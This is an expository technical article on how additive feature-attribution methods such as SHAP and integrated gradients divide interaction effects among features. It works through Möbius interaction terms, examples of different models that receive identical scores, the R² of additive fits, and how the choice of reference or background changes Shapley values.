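# How per-feature attribution scores split and hide interactions between features

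## Feature scores, reference inputs and interactions

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine learning model by giving each input feature a score. The model may be a neural network or a collection of decision trees, and the features may be the fields of a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. A score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Two widely used families of methods are SHAP, which applies the Shapley value from cooperative game theory to model predictions, and integrated gradients (IG), which adds up a model's gradient along a straight line between two inputs.

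Such a list is easy to read when each feature has its own separate effect. In many models, however, the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Income may strongly affect a credit model's output when the applicant has large debts, and hardly affect it otherwise. Part of the output then comes from the two features together, and a list with one number per feature has no separate entry for that part. The method has to add it to the individual scores by some rule, which the reader of the scores seldom sees.

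### Scores relative to a reference

Write f for the model and x = (x₁, …, x_n) for the input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave additive attribution its standard definition. The explanation is itself a small model,

g(z) = s₀ + s₁z₁ + … + s_n z_n,

where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, s_i is the score of feature i, and s₀ is a constant. They showed that six existing methods share this form. One is LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs in the neighbourhood of a single input; another is DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference backwards through a neural network. The methods disagree about how to compute the scores, but all of them treat the output as a constant plus one number per present feature.

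A model usually cannot run with a field left blank, so a reference input x′, which many papers call the baseline, provides values to represent absent features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivated the idea by noting that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They proposed a black image as the reference for image recognition and an all-zero embedding vector for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network.

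An attribution therefore explains why the model gave this output rather than the reference output. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argued that the user should choose the reference deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, rather than with all the essays. They also tried this on a model that predicts loan defaults, using data from the lender Lending Club. The model had given a high-income applicant a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When they compared the applicant with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of about zero. When they kept the same model and applicant but compared only with accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, the three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

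Most additive methods also aim for completeness, the requirement that the scores account for the whole difference between the two outputs:

s₁ + … + s_n = f(x) − f(x′).

Other papers call completeness "efficiency" or "local accuracy". Sundararajan and colleagues thought it especially desirable where people use the output as a quantity, as when a model estimates insurance premiums. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the score of feature i in a linear model with coefficients β_i as β_i(x_i − x′_i). These scores sum to the difference in output, so completeness holds automatically. For other models, completeness is only one equation in n unknowns, so it fixes the total but not how that total is divided among the features.

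### Switching features on one at a time

To study the division, we need the model's output on inputs that take some feature values from x and the rest from x′. For a set S of features, the value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others are treated as absent. With a single reference input, v(∅) = f(x′), and v of the full set is f(x). A model with n features has 2ⁿ such values.

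A feature can be "absent" in at least three ways. It can take a fixed value from x′. It can take values from a set of background inputs, in which case v(S) is the average output over that set. Or v(S) can be a conditional average, taken only over inputs that agree with x on the features in S. The conditional average also mixes in correlations between features, because knowing the present features changes the likely values of the absent ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then approximated it with the background average by assuming that features are independent. The choice remains unsettled. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent absence, and none was best on every measure.

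The difference can be large even for very simple models. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features. The seven unused features got scores of zero with a fixed reference but non-zero scores with conditional averages.

It is easiest to work out what happens to joint effects with a single fixed reference. Starting there loses little generality, because Merrick and Taly proved that the Shapley values for a background average are the average of the Shapley values for each background input separately. This does not hold for conditional averages.

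### Interactions

Take two features. If feature 2 is absent, adding feature 1 changes the output by v({1}) − v(∅). If feature 2 is present, adding feature 1 changes it by v({1,2}) − v({2}). The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

Swapping the labels 1 and 2 leaves the expression unchanged, so the interaction belongs to the pair and has no direction. It is zero exactly when the features' joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. A positive value means that the features together raise the output by more than that sum, and a negative value means that they raise it by less, as happens when either feature alone is enough to produce the full increase. Epidemiologists use the same formula for the risks from two exposures and call it the interaction contrast, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter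 regularization and model selection*.

The interaction depends on the scale of the output, a point that *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* stresses for medical studies. Suppose a model outputs 1 at the reference, 2 with feature 1 added, 3 with feature 2 added and 6 with both. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a log scale, the interaction is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0. A classifier can therefore have an interaction in its odds and none in its log-odds, even though its decisions are the same on either scale.

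The interaction also depends on the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product f = x₁x₂ at the input (1,1) as a running example. From the reference (0,0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. From the reference (1,0), feature 1 already has its input value, so changing feature 2 alone produces the whole change in output, and the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0.

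Butler and colleagues emphasise that interaction concerns how the model uses the features. Correlation, by contrast, is a tendency of two features to take related values in the data. The product 3x₁x₂ has an interaction even if x₁ and x₂ are statistically independent, and the sum x₁ + x₂ has none even if x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

Conditional averaging can produce a nonzero interaction score even when the model uses only one feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the model f = x₁, which ignores its second input, on data where both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. At the input (1,1), the conditional averages are v(∅) = 1/2 and v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1,2}) = 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1 in this data. The interaction formula then gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2. With background averages, v({2})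 falls to 1/2, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the background average is the right one. They argue that keeping a feature means intervening to set that input to its actual value, which leaves the distribution of the dropped features unchanged.

In a hiring example from Merrick and Taly, a model recommends applicants for a moving company based only on whether they are male. Being male is correlated with lifting well in the data. For a man who lifts well, conditional averaging gives both features a score of 0.05, while averaging over background data gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. The second pair of scores is much more useful to an auditor looking for discrimination.

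### Interaction terms for any set of features

Three or more features can also act jointly, in ways that no pair among them accounts for. The interaction term a(S) extends the difference of differences to a set S of any size:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. The signs alternate with the size of T. This is inclusion and exclusion: each step takes away what smaller sets already explain and puts back what it has taken away twice. For the empty set the formula gives a(∅) = v(∅), the output at the reference. For one feature it gives a({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅), the main effect, which is the change from adding feature i alone. For two it gives the interaction above, and for three

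a({1,2,3}) = v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) − v(∅).

Mathematicians call a(S) the Möbius coefficient, and game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. Methods for explaining models still use it. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), for example, computes these terms for the change from a baseline to a counterfactual input.

What makes the terms useful is that they add back up to the value function. For every set S,

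v(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) contains a short proof. Replace each a(T) by its definition, so that the right-hand side becomes a sum of values v(R) with plus and minus signs, and ask how often a particular v(R) appears. It appears once for every set T that contains R and lies inside S, with the sign (−1)^(|T|−|R|). Let k be the number of features in S but not in R. There are "k choose j" ways for T to add j of them to R, each with the sign (−1)^j, so the total coefficient on v(R) is

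Σ (k choose j)(−1)^j = (1 − 1)^k, summed over j from 0 to k.

This is one when k = 0, that is, when R = S, and zero when k is at least 1, so every term except v(S) cancels.

No other assignment of numbers to sets has this property for every S, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) note in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. The terms therefore describe the value function completely, but there are many of them. Ten features have 1,024 terms and twenty have more than a million, which partly explains the appeal of a list with one score per feature.

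Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, treat each term as a function of the input. The term for S depends only on the features in S, and it is zero when any of them equals its reference value. One of their examples is f = a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂², with constants a, b, c and d and the reference (0,0). The main effect of feature 1 is bx₁², that of feature 2 is c sin x₂, and the interaction is dx₁x₂². Both main effects are non-linear but involve only one feature each, so a model can be strongly non-linear without any interaction.

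### A worked example

Let f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃, with the input (1,1,1) and the reference (0,0,0). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the same function with an added constant of −15, which would lower every value of v by 15 and change only the term a(∅). The three features have eight subsets.

| Present features S | Input to the model | v(S) | Interaction term a(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
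| {1} | (1,0,0) | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| {2} | (0,1,0) | −3 | −3 − 0 = −3 |
| {3} | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| {1,2} | (1,1,0) | −1 | −1 − 2 + 3 + 0 = 0 |
| {1,3} | (1,0,1) | 3 | 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| {2,3} | (0,1,1) | −3 | −3 + 3 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| {1,2,3} | (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 + 1 − 3 + 3 + 2 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Three terms are nonzero: 2 for feature 1, −3 for feature 2, and 1 for features 1 and 3 together. They match the coefficients of the formula, although the calculation used only the model's outputs. Any row of the table can be recovered by adding the terms for the features in that row and their combinations. For {1,3}, this gives v({1,3}) = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.

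The output at (1,1,1) is 0, the same as at the reference, so completeness requires the three scores to sum to zero. The main effects add 2 to feature 1's score and −3 to feature 2's, which leaves 1 to assign. This 1 disappears if either feature 1 or feature 3 returns to its reference value, so the model's outputs do not determine which of the two should receive it. Giving it to feature 1 produces the scores (3, −3, 0), in which feature 3 looks irrelevant. Giving it to feature 3 produces (2, −3, 1), in which feature 3 looks like an independent contributor, although switching it on alone does not change the output. Splitting it evenly produces (2.5, −3, 0.5). All three lists satisfy completeness, and Shapley values and integrated gradients each assign the 1 by a fixed rule.

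## Why one number per feature cannot represent an interaction

The 1 left over in the last example came from a single interaction term, but a model can have far more. An additive explanation includes one of the 2ⁿ terms a(S), a(∅), as its constant, and its n scores have to represent the other 2ⁿ − 1. Two features leave 3 terms for 2 scores, three features leave 7 terms for 3 scores, and ten features leave 1,023 terms for 10 scores. Many different models must therefore have the same scores.

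The Shapley value of a feature, its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added, is a weighted sum of interaction terms. With ten features, the ten scores place only ten conditions on 1,023 unknown terms, so the terms can vary in 1,013 independent directions while every score stays the same. With three features, there are four such directions. Any other rule that computes each feature's score as a weighted sum of the terms leaves the same number of directions, though it changes which models receive identical scores.

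For example, suppose features 2 and 3 each have a main effect of 1 and do not interact. If both main effects drop to 0 and the pair's interaction term rises from 0 to 2, neither feature's Shapley value changes. Shapley values split a pair's term equally, so each feature loses 1 from its main effect and gains 1 from the interaction.

### Two models with the same scores

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares an additive model, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with a product model, x₁ + 2x₂x₃, in which x₂ and x₃ interact. At the input (1,1,1), both models output 3 and have Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1. The paper averages over independent background features with mean zero, but using the single reference (0,0,0) gives each model the same value function.

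| Present features S | v(S) for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | v(S) for x₁ + 2x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 0 |
| {3} | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | 3 |

The models disagree in four of the eight rows. If feature 2 is reset from the full input to its reference value, the additive model's output drops from 3 to 2, and the product model's drops from 3 to 1. If feature 3 is then reset too, the additive model's output drops by another 1, while the product model's stays the same. In the product model, feature 2 contributes 2 when feature 3 is present and 0 when it is absent, but never 1, which is its score.

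Butler and colleagues point out that one cannot measure the influence of x₁ on f(x₁, x₂) without either fixing x₂ or averaging over it. Here the Shapley value averages 0 and 2. Integrated gradients would not distinguish the two models either. Sarpong and Commey show that, from a zero reference, integrated gradients also gives each factor of x₁x₂ half of the product, and the same holds for 2x₂x₃.

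Kumar and colleagues consider what happens when a user raises a feature above its current value. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.2 to the product model, twice as much as raising x₁ by the same amount. In the additive model, the two changes have equal effects. Sivill and Flach (2023) discuss the same product model in *Shapley Sets*. They accept that equal scores make sense as an account of how much each feature contributed to the change in the prediction, but they object that the scores do not reflect how the model behaves when its inputs change.

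That complaint is fair, but scores and slopes can differ without an interaction. The model x₁² + x₂ + x₃ has no interactions and also has scores of (1,1,1) at this input, yet a small increase in x₁ moves its output about twice as much as an equal increase in x₂. A score covers the whole change from the reference value to the input value, so if the output curves in between, the slope at the input can differ from the score. The rows of the table are better evidence of an interaction because they use only the reference and input values that the scores refer to.

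Such pairs of models are not rare. The models 3x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ also output 3 at (1,1,1), and both are symmetric in their three features. Any method that satisfies completeness and gives interchangeable features equal scores must therefore return (1,1,1) for both, even though resetting feature 2 to 0 lowers the output by 3 in the first model and by 2 in the second.

Trained models also produce such pairs. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) measured each feature's effect twice, first with only that feature set to its actual value in a background row, and then with all the other features at their actual values too. Oh used these effects, and what the other features do without it, to label whether the feature acts the same way in both settings or whether the other features amplify it, make it redundant, switch it off or reverse its direction. In random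 forests trained on insurance, wine, housing and bicycle-rental data, Oh then paired cases from the same dataset whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Between 45% and 57% of these pairs had different labels. The comparison covers only the 812 of 3,360 cases in which the feature had a relevant effect and a label that was stable under resampling. The labels also depend on thresholds, so some pairs with different labels may differ only slightly.

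### How much an additive fit captures

A pair of examples shows that scores lose something, but not how much. One way to measure the loss is to treat the 2ⁿ patterns of present and absent features as data points and to predict v(S) from them with the additive formula

c + b₁z₁ + … + b_n z_n,

where z_i again marks the presence of feature i. Least squares picks the constant and the coefficients, and every pattern has equal weight. The R² of this additive fit is the share of the variance of v that it captures. Since least squares finds the best coefficients, no list of scores from any method can achieve a higher R² over these patterns.

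Across all patterns, the presence of one feature is uncorrelated with the presence of any other, so the coefficient b_i is the average of v over the patterns that contain feature i minus the average over the patterns that do not. Each z_i has a variance of 1/4, so the fitted values have a variance of (b₁² + … + b_n²)/4. Dividing this by the total variance of v gives R².

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, so v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 0. The average output is 1/2 whether feature 1 is present or absent, and the same is true of feature 2. Both coefficients in the best additive fit are therefore zero, which leaves the constant 1/2. This fit has an R² of 0, even though the two features completely determine the output.

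An AND of two features is 1 when both are present and 0 for the other three inputs. Consider the least-squares additive fit with all four inputs weighted equally. The average output is 1/2 when feature 1 is present and 0 when it is absent, so its coefficient is 1/2. By symmetry, feature 2 has the same coefficient, and the constant is −1/4. The fitted values are −1/4 with neither feature present, 1/4 with either one alone, and 3/4 with both, and each differs from the true value by 1/4. The fitted values have variance (1/4 + 1/4)/4 = 1/8 and the AND has variance 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, so R² is 2/3.

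The same steps work for an AND of n features:

1. The output is 1 in one pattern out of 2ⁿ, so its mean is 1/2ⁿ and its variance is 1/2ⁿ − 1/4ⁿ = (2ⁿ − 1)/4ⁿ.
2. Half of the patterns contain feature i, and one of those has the output 1. The average is 2/2ⁿ with the feature and 0 without it, so b_i = 2/2ⁿ.
3. The captured variance is n × (4/4ⁿ)/4 = n/4ⁿ.
4. Dividing the captured variance by the total gives R² = n/(2ⁿ − 1).

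| Features in the AND | R² of the additive fit | Fitted output with all features present (true output: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 ≈ 67% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3/7 ≈ 43% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5/31 ≈ 16% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10/1,023 ≈ 1% | 0.01 |

With ten features, the typical error of the fit is only about 0.03, because the true output is 0 in 1,023 of the 1,024 patterns and the fit stays close to 0 everywhere. The one large error is on the pattern with all ten features present, which is the prediction that needs explaining. Scores that satisfy completeness get that pattern right but get others wrong. If the ten features share the output equally, each scores 0.1, so the scores of any nine add up to 0.9, although the model outputs 0 when only nine are present.

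The best additive fit to the product model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1/2, which is the additive model minus 1/2. The fit has an R² of 3/4.

These figures depend on weighting all patterns equally. With ten features, about two thirds of the patterns have four, five or six features present, and a user may care little about inputs so far from the real one. If the fit covers only the full input and the ten patterns that lack a single feature, a coefficient of 1 for each feature and a constant of −9 reproduce the ten-way AND exactly, and R² is 1. These scores fully describe what happens when exactly one feature is removed. But they add up to 10, while the output changed by 1, so they violate completeness.

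### When the scores lose nothing

With all patterns included, R² equals 1 exactly when each feature contributes the same amount whatever else is present. This means that for each feature i, v(S with i added) − v(S) is the same for every set S that does not contain i. All interaction terms are then zero, and v(S) is the reference output plus the main effects of the features in S. The n scores and the reference output are therefore enough to reconstruct all 2ⁿ outputs. Kumar and colleagues call such a value function "inessential", a term from game theory, and note that each feature's Shapley value is then its main effect.

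This holds for every input if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n). Sivill and Flach call such a function fully additively separable. For other models, it holds only for some inputs and references. For example, it holds for x₁x₂ at the input (1,1) with the reference (1,0).

The guarantee holds for a fixed reference and for background averages. It can fail for conditional averages when features are correlated, as it did for f = x₁ earlier. Kumar and colleagues compute the scores for the linear model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1,1), where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is α. Given x₁ = 1, the expected value of x₂ is α, so v({1}) = 1 + 3α. Similarly, v({2}) = 3 + α, while v({1,2}) = 4. The interaction term is 4 − (1 + 3α) − (3 + α) = −4α, and the Shapley values are 1 + α and 3 − α. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores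 approach 2, even though the coefficients are 1 and 3.

The condition can also hold for one feature and fail for the others. In the product model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, adding feature 1 raises the output by 1 in every row of the table, so its score of 1 fully describes its effect. Features 2 and 3 also score 1, but each of their scores is an average of 0 and 2, which the list of scores does not show.

### Bounds on insertion and deletion error

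You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure the loss with absolute errors. They study neural networks that build their output as a sum of contributions, but their bounds for one contribution per feature apply to any list of scores s₁, …, s_n. In an insertion test, the features in S are added to an all-zero reference. In a deletion test, they are removed from the full input. Each test compares the change in output with the sum of the scores in S:

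insertion error = |v(S) − v(∅) − Σ s_i|

deletion error = |v(all features) − v(all features except S) − Σ s_i|

You and colleagues add up each error over all 2ⁿ choices of S and ask how small the best possible scores can make the total. This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose "dual" gives lower bounds on the answer. They prove one such bound for the deletion error of a product of all n features, which is the n-way AND when the features are zeros and ones, and another for the insertion error of a sum of two overlapping products. In the sum, the features fall into three equal groups A, B and C. One product multiplies the features in A and B, and the other multiplies those in B and C. They describe the features in such a product as correlated, but the difficulty is an interaction in the sense used here.

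The theorems state each bound as the solution of an optimisation problem, without giving a rate of growth. To estimate the rate, You et al. solved the problems numerically for n = 2 to 20 features and fitted curves to the results. The fitted total is −1.030 + exp(−1.171 + 0.665n) for deletion and 4.778 + exp(1.332 + 0.198n) for insertion. They conjecture that the exponential trend continues as n grows.

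On the fitted curves, the total error over all 2ⁿ subsets grows exponentially, but the average error per subset shrinks as features are added. Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets but eventually multiplies the total error by only about 1.9 for deletion and 1.2 for insertion.

For deletion from the n-way AND, a short calculation confirms this. Removing any k features, with k at least 1, lowers the output by 1. The features play identical roles, so it is enough to consider equal scores t, and the total error is

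Σ (n choose k)|1 − kt|, summed over k from 1 to n.

When n is even, this is smallest at t = 2/n, where the total is "n choose n/2" minus 1. For 10 features the total is 251 over 1,024 subsets, an average of 0.245. For 20 features it is 184,755 over 1,048,576 subsets, an average of 0.176. The total keeps growing exponentially beyond 20 features, as You and colleagues conjectured, but the average falls towards zero, roughly as 0.8/√n.

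The insertion average falls much faster. A list of zeros is wrong only when S contains all of A and B or all of B and C, and its total error is 2 × 2^(n/3). With 18 features, that is 128 over 262,144 subsets, an average below 0.0005. For a single product, You et al. prove that the total insertion error of the list of zeros is even smaller, at most 1, since the list fails only when every feature is present. A low average is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good, because a list of zeros can achieve one while explaining nothing. Its largest error is again on the full input.

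The growing totals show that no list of scores passes every deletion test, even for a function as simple as a two-way AND. They do not support the broader conclusion You et al. draw, that models with one contribution per feature are fundamentally incapable of modelling high-dimensional data. You et al. contrast this simple case with an earlier impossibility theorem for feature attribution, which concerned complicated models with many linear pieces. They also prove that one number for each group of multiplied features brings both errors to zero.

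### Dividing a joint effect into shares

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) argued that when causes interact, nobody can assign each of them a quantity of the individual result. If two men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his share of the wall, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick measures nothing of interest. Analysis of variance instead measures how much of the variation in a population goes with variation in each cause. Lewontin objected that this amount depends on the population's mix of genotypes and environments, unless their effects add. He wanted biologists to study the table of outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment, which v(S) provides for the features of a single prediction. His argument does not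 rule out dividing joint effects by a rule such as Shapley values, but it implies that the shares depend on the rule and the chosen background as well as on the causes.

A summary can still be useful when it loses information. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations of models with statistics such as the mean and the median. Neither shows whether a distribution is skewed, but economists use both to describe incomes because they know which questions each can answer. On this view, losing 1,013 directions is no worse than losing the individual data points when taking an average. But the summary must have a clear connection to the question someone is asking. Bordt and colleagues think that most attribution methods fail this condition, since they all claim to show which features are important and often give very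 different answers. In the product model, feature 2's score of 1 correctly gives its average contribution over all orders, but not how far the output falls without it, which is 2. Bordt and colleagues also list common misreadings, including the belief that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant to the prediction. At the input (1,1), both features of XOR have a Shapley value of zero, yet changing either one flips the output.

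## How Shapley values divide an interaction

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which groups of players earn a payoff together. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes it as an estimate, made before the game, of what a player will receive. In feature attribution, the players are the features, and the payoff of a group S is v(S) − v(∅), the change in output when those features take their actual values.

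### Averaging over orders

Pick an order, start at the reference, and switch the features to their actual values in that order. Each switch changes the output by some amount, which counts as the contribution of the feature just switched. The Shapley value of feature i is its average contribution over all n! orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(P with i added) − v(P)], summed over all orders,

where P is the set of features that come before i. The contribution depends on which features are in P but not on how they are arranged, so the sum can also run over sets. A set with p features comes before i in p!(n − p − 1)! of the orders, and that number divided by n! is its weight. With ten features, this replaces 3,628,800 orders with 512 sets for each feature.

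The model from the first section outputs 1 at the reference, 2 with feature 1 added, 3 with feature 2 added and 6 with both. The two features can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| 2, then 1 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 3 |

The contributions in each order sum to 5, the whole change in output, so their averages do too. The main effects are 1 and 2, and the interaction term is 2. In both orders, the feature added first receives only its main effect, while the one added second receives its main effect plus the whole interaction. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so its average includes half of the interaction.

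The equal split therefore depends on counting both orders. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) discusses a variant that keeps only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If feature 1 is a cause of feature 2, only the first row of the table remains, so the scores are 1 and 4, and feature 2 receives the entire interaction.

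### Equal shares of every term

The same thing happens with sets of any size. Each interaction term is divided equally among its members:

φ_i = Σ a(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

The proof uses four conditions, or axioms, the first of which is completeness. Symmetry means that two features receive the same score if adding either one to any set of the other features has the same effect. An inactive feature, meaning one that never changes the output, scores zero. Additivity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

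1. For each non-empty set S, define a small value function that equals a(S) when all the features in S are present and 0 otherwise.
2. Since v(T) is the sum of the terms a(S) for all S inside T, v is the constant v(∅) plus all these small functions. By additivity, a feature's score for v is the sum of its scores for the parts. The constant adds nothing, because no feature changes it.
3. In the function for S, features outside S are inactive, so they score zero.
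4. The features inside S are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores.
5. By completeness, those scores sum to a(S), so each one is a(S)/|S|. Adding up over all S gives the rule.

Any method that satisfies the four axioms must therefore produce these scores. Averaging over orders is such a method. It produces the fraction 1/|S| because the small function for S changes only when the last member of S arrives, and each member is last in 1/|S| of the orders.

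Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit the equal-division rule to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who noted it in 1963, and cite Grabisch (1997) for a proof that the Shapley value is the only linear method that divides terms this way. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the rule for models whose terms vary with the input, within a broader result about scores for groups of features. They list three other groups who rediscovered versions of the rule between 2020 and 2023. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, trace the rule to Shapley's original paper and advise newcomers to learn the Shapley value from it, because they find it more intuitive than the usual formula.

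For the earlier example f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃, the rule selects the even split, with scores of 2.5, −3 and 0.5.

Methods that don't satisfy completeness can assign other fractions. The Banzhaf value, an older measure of voting power, averages a feature's contributions with equal weight on every set of other features, while the Shapley value puts equal weight on every order. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) show in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that the Banzhaf value gives each member of S the fraction 1/2^(|S|−1) of the term. For pairs this is again one half. In a group of three, each member gets a quarter, and the remaining quarter is not assigned to any feature. In an AND of ten features, each Banzhaf value is 1/512 and each Shapley value is 1/10.

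The figure of 1/512 has already appeared, as the coefficient 2/2ⁿ in the best additive fit to the ten-way AND. The two are always equal, because both are the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it absent. Shapley values also come from a least-squares fit, but one with different weights. Each set of s features gets a weight proportional to

1 / [(n choose s) × s × (n − s)],

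which is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to be exact at the reference and at the full input. Enouen and Liu credit this characterisation to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues, and Lundberg and Lee used it to compute SHAP values.

### What equal shares leave out

For the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2,2), with the reference (0,0), the output is 2¹⁰¹. All of it comes from the interaction, and the Shapley value splits it equally, giving each feature 2¹⁰⁰. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this division unsophisticated and intuitively wrong, since x₁ has a much larger role in the formula.

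A Shapley value with a single reference uses only the model's outputs at (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2). For the model x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, these are 0, 0, 0 and 2¹⁰¹. The model 2⁹⁹x₁x₂ has the same four outputs, and its two features are interchangeable, so any method that uses only these outputs and satisfies symmetry must give the features equal scores in both models. The exponent matters at other inputs. Near (2,2), a 1% increase in x₁ multiplies the output of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ by about 2.7, while a 1% increase in x₂ raises it by 1%. Integrated gradients also uses inputs between (0,0) and (2,2), and gives nearly all the credit to x₁.

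Equal division can also hide how large the feature values are. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of n independent features that each have mean zero, with absent features averaged over the data. If any feature is absent, its factor averages to zero, so v(S) = 0 for every set except the full one. The only nonzero term is the one for all n features, and dividing it equally gives each feature a Shapley value of f(x)/n, regardless of the feature's own value.

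Suppose that two such features each have a standard deviation of 1, and the input is (3, 0.1). The output is 0.3, and both features score 0.15, although the first is far from its average and the second is almost at it. Arguably, x₂ keeps the output low, since changing it from 0.1 to 1 would raise the output from 0.3 to 3. The scores do not show this because the positive and negative values of x₂ in the background cancel out. They do correctly reflect that averaging over either feature reduces the expected output to 0.

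A third consequence is that a word's share of an interaction depends on how the input is divided into features. Zheng and colleagues use the sentence "It was raining cats and dogs outside", in which a language model may combine the four words "raining cats and dogs" to recognise heavy rain. If each word is a feature, "raining" gets a quarter of that joint effect. If "raining" is split into "rain" and "-ing", five features each get a fifth, so the two parts of "raining" together get two fifths, even though the model and the sentence are the same. Zheng and colleagues argue that such conflicts are unavoidable. They propose a separate score for a group of features, which includes a proportional share of every interaction that contains the whole group and leaves out interactions that contain only part of it.

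### The reference changes what there is to divide

The equal-division rule applies to the terms a(S), and these depend on the reference. For the product x₁x₂ with the reference (x′₁, x′₂), they are

a({1}) = x′₂(x₁ − x′₁), a({2}) = x′₁(x₂ − x′₂), a({1,2}) = (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ − x′₂).

Each main effect contains the other feature's reference value as a factor, so both main effects are zero when the reference is (0,0). With any other reference, part of the product is counted as main effects. The table shows three references for the input (10,2), where the output is 20.

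| Reference | Output at the reference | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 and 10 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 13.5 and 5.5 |
| (9,1) | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 and 9.5 |

Depending on the reference, the two features are equally important, x₁ is more important, or x₂ is. All three answers are valid. From (9,1), x₁ rises by only a ninth while x₂ doubles, so most of the increase from 9 to 20 is due to x₂. From (1,1), x₁ increases tenfold while x₂ doubles, so x₁ scores 13.5 and x₂ scores 5.5. Each of these scores includes 4.5 from the interaction.

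Averaging over background data has a similar effect. Bordt and von Luxburg give the main effect of a feature as the average output with that feature fixed at its actual value, minus the overall average. For feature 1, the first average includes whatever x₁ does jointly with the typical values of x₂, so that part of the joint effect becomes part of feature 1's main effect. The next table uses three small backgrounds for the same model and input, all with x₁ averaging 5 and x₂ averaging 1.

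| Background inputs | Average output | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (10,2) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| (0,2), (10,0) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 and 10 |
| All four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 and 7.5 |

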